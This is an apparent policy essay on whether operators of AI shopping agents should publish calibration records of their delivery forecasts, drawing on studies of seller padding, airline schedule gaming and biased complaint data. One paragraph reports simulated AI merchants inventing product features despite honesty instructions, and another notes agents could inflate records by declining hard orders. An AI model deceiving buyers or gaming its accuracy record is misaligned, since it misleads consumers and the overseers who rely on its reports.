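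Promised dates similarly affect who buys. In the Collage.com experiment, *Sooner or Later?* found that promising delivery a day later reduced sales by about as much as promising it a day sooner raised them. Customers who still buy when the promised date is later probably have less urgent orders, so two policies may have different outcomes partly because they attract different buyers.

When some delivery records are missing, auditors should report the whole range of possible on-time rates. Suppose the carrier's data for 200 orders show 160 on time and 10 late, with nothing for the other 30. Leaving out the 30 gives an on-time rate of 94%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 80%, if all 30 were late or lost, to 95%, if all were on time. If an agent had given every order a 90% chance of arriving on time, these data wouldn't show whether it was overconfident or too cautious.

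Complaints are a poor measure of how often parcels arrive late. If 10% of parcels are late and 30% of the people affected complain, an operator that counts complaints will record a late rate of 3%. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that misled buyers complain less about trusted sellers and that some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Ratings have a different bias. *Please Arrive On Time* (Nozari and Alavi, 2026), a study of more than 11 million purchases, found that customers were more likely to leave a rating when a delivery was late or early, so rated orders include too many of both. Carrier scans avoid these problems, though they can also be wrong.

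An old record may not apply to a new model. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. On a test of general assistants, however, the ability to tell successes from failures had not improved, and it had worsened in some of the newest models. They recommend repeating tests over time. An operator that switches models should start a new record rather than keep advertising the old one. It should also report each season separately, because an agent that is 10 points too pessimistic in summer and 10 points too optimistic in December can appear perfectly calibrated over the year.

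### Who gains from optimism or padding

An operator that earns a fee per sale gains if its agent overstates the chance of on-time delivery, because fewer consumers will go elsewhere. If the operator must pay for missed dates, it gains when the agent adds extra time to the delivery dates it quotes. Sellers have faced both incentives for years, and their behavior is the best available guide to how operators might respond.

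In its 2026 notice *New handling time requirements for seller-fulfilled products*, Amazon said that promising delivery one day sooner increases sales by 5% on average, far more than the 0.73% at Collage.com. Yet Amazon found that many sellers stated longer handling times than they needed. Its penalties probably contributed, because sellers that ship their own orders have had to deliver at least 90% of them on time since September 2024 to keep their products listed. One seller replied that the extra days were deliberate, in case workers fell ill or stock ran out.

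Amazon now penalizes padding too. Since June 29, 2026, it has flagged products that consistently ship at least a day faster than the seller's stated shipping time, and it takes over that setting if the seller doesn't correct it within 30 days. Such rules can lead sellers to delay shipping instead. When Amazon announced a milder version in 2024, one seller planned to ship most orders at the last minute so that the padded setting would look accurate.

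Sellers can benefit from padding delivery estimates even without penalties. In *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces*, Xie, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that customers of a food delivery platform were more likely to order again if their food came sooner than expected. They estimate that cautious delivery times gain more future orders than they lose at the time of sale. For parcels, however, Nozari and Alavi found that early deliveries lowered ratings by an average of 0.2 and late ones by 0.4. The results may differ because customers welcome hot food early, while an early parcel may arrive when nobody is home. Food and drink was also the only category in which Nozari and Alavi found a small benefit from early delivery, among experienced customers.

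Telling an agent to be honest may not overcome these incentives. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, AI merchants competing for sales invented product features in 63–80% of listings despite an instruction to be truthful. They invented far fewer when lying reduced their reputation and sales and they were also prompted to reflect on the loss. The merchants wrote listings, not delivery forecasts, but an operator that rewards its agent for completed sales should expect similar pressure on the agent's forecasts.

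### Whether operators should publish their records

No operator seems to publish its buying agent's delivery forecasts alongside the outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues maintain a public dashboard of models' calibration, discrimination and Brier scores, but the scores come from benchmark tasks rather than real orders.

Another precedent is ERC-8004, a blockchain standard introduced in January 2026 that lets anyone record feedback about an AI agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined it on three blockchains and found that little of the feedback was tied to verifiable transactions. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Manipulating a reputation cost a median of less than six cents. By September 1, the registry had 505,567 feedback entries, but *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports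 that a single address had written every entry on one of the blockchains. A published record is evidently of little use unless someone ties each entry to a real order.

Large US airlines have the longest experience with compulsory publication. They have had to report their on-time performance since 1987. In *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) studied three airlines that became subject to the rule later. They lengthened their scheduled flight times by an average of 1.4 minutes, and competitors on the same routes added about 2.3 minutes. Actual flight times didn't change, but the longer schedules improved reported punctuality by 15% for airlines already covered by the rule.

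Forbes, Yuan and Lederman found in *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (2018) that scheduled flight times were about eight minutes longer in 2016 than in 1990 for the same airline, route and month. Arrival delays fell even though flights took longer. Yimga and Gorjidooz associate such padding with losses for consumers in *Airline schedule padding and consumer choice behavior* (2019).

The official ranking counts a flight as late only if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule, which created another way to cheat. In 1995 Continental Airlines began paying each employee $65 for every month it ranked in the top five. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) found that its planes then taxied to the gate about 13% faster when they were about to be 15 minutes late than when they were less than 10 minutes late. Some of the improvement was real and some was misreporting.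 Airlines without such bonuses showed no sign of this.

This is strong evidence against making operators publish only an on-time rate, but weaker evidence against making them publish forecasts and proper scores. The airlines could add minutes without hurting their ranking, whereas the interval score gets worse with every extra day in a window. Scores without a cutoff would also give operators no reason to concentrate on orders near a threshold.

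The main argument for compulsory publication is that a consumer who places a few orders a month can't collect enough outcomes to judge an agent, while the operator already has them. If publication were voluntary, operators with poor records could withhold them. Publication would also let researchers check advertised accuracy and let consumers with deadlines choose an agent whose warnings are usually right.

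Opponents could reasonably object that an operator serving remote areas would look worse than one serving cities, even if its forecasts were better. An agent could also improve its record by declining difficult orders or refusing to give a probability. Detailed purchase records could compromise customers' privacy, and an operator that published honest figures might give evidence to people who want to sue it.

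Most of these problems bear more on how operators should publish their scores than on whether they should. Breaking results down by region and type of order would make comparisons fairer, and reporting how many orders had no forecast would reveal agents that forecast only selected orders. To protect customers, an independent auditor could check individual records in private and publish only totals. The legal risk is harder to remove. Lawmakers might have to limit the use of published scores in lawsuits so that operators report them honestly.

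Small operators have the best case for an exemption from publishing their results. If an operator had made only 20 forecasts of 90%, the share that came true would mostly reflect luck. The airline rule covers only carriers above a set share of US domestic passenger revenue, and a rule for buying agents could apply only to operators above a minimum number of orders.
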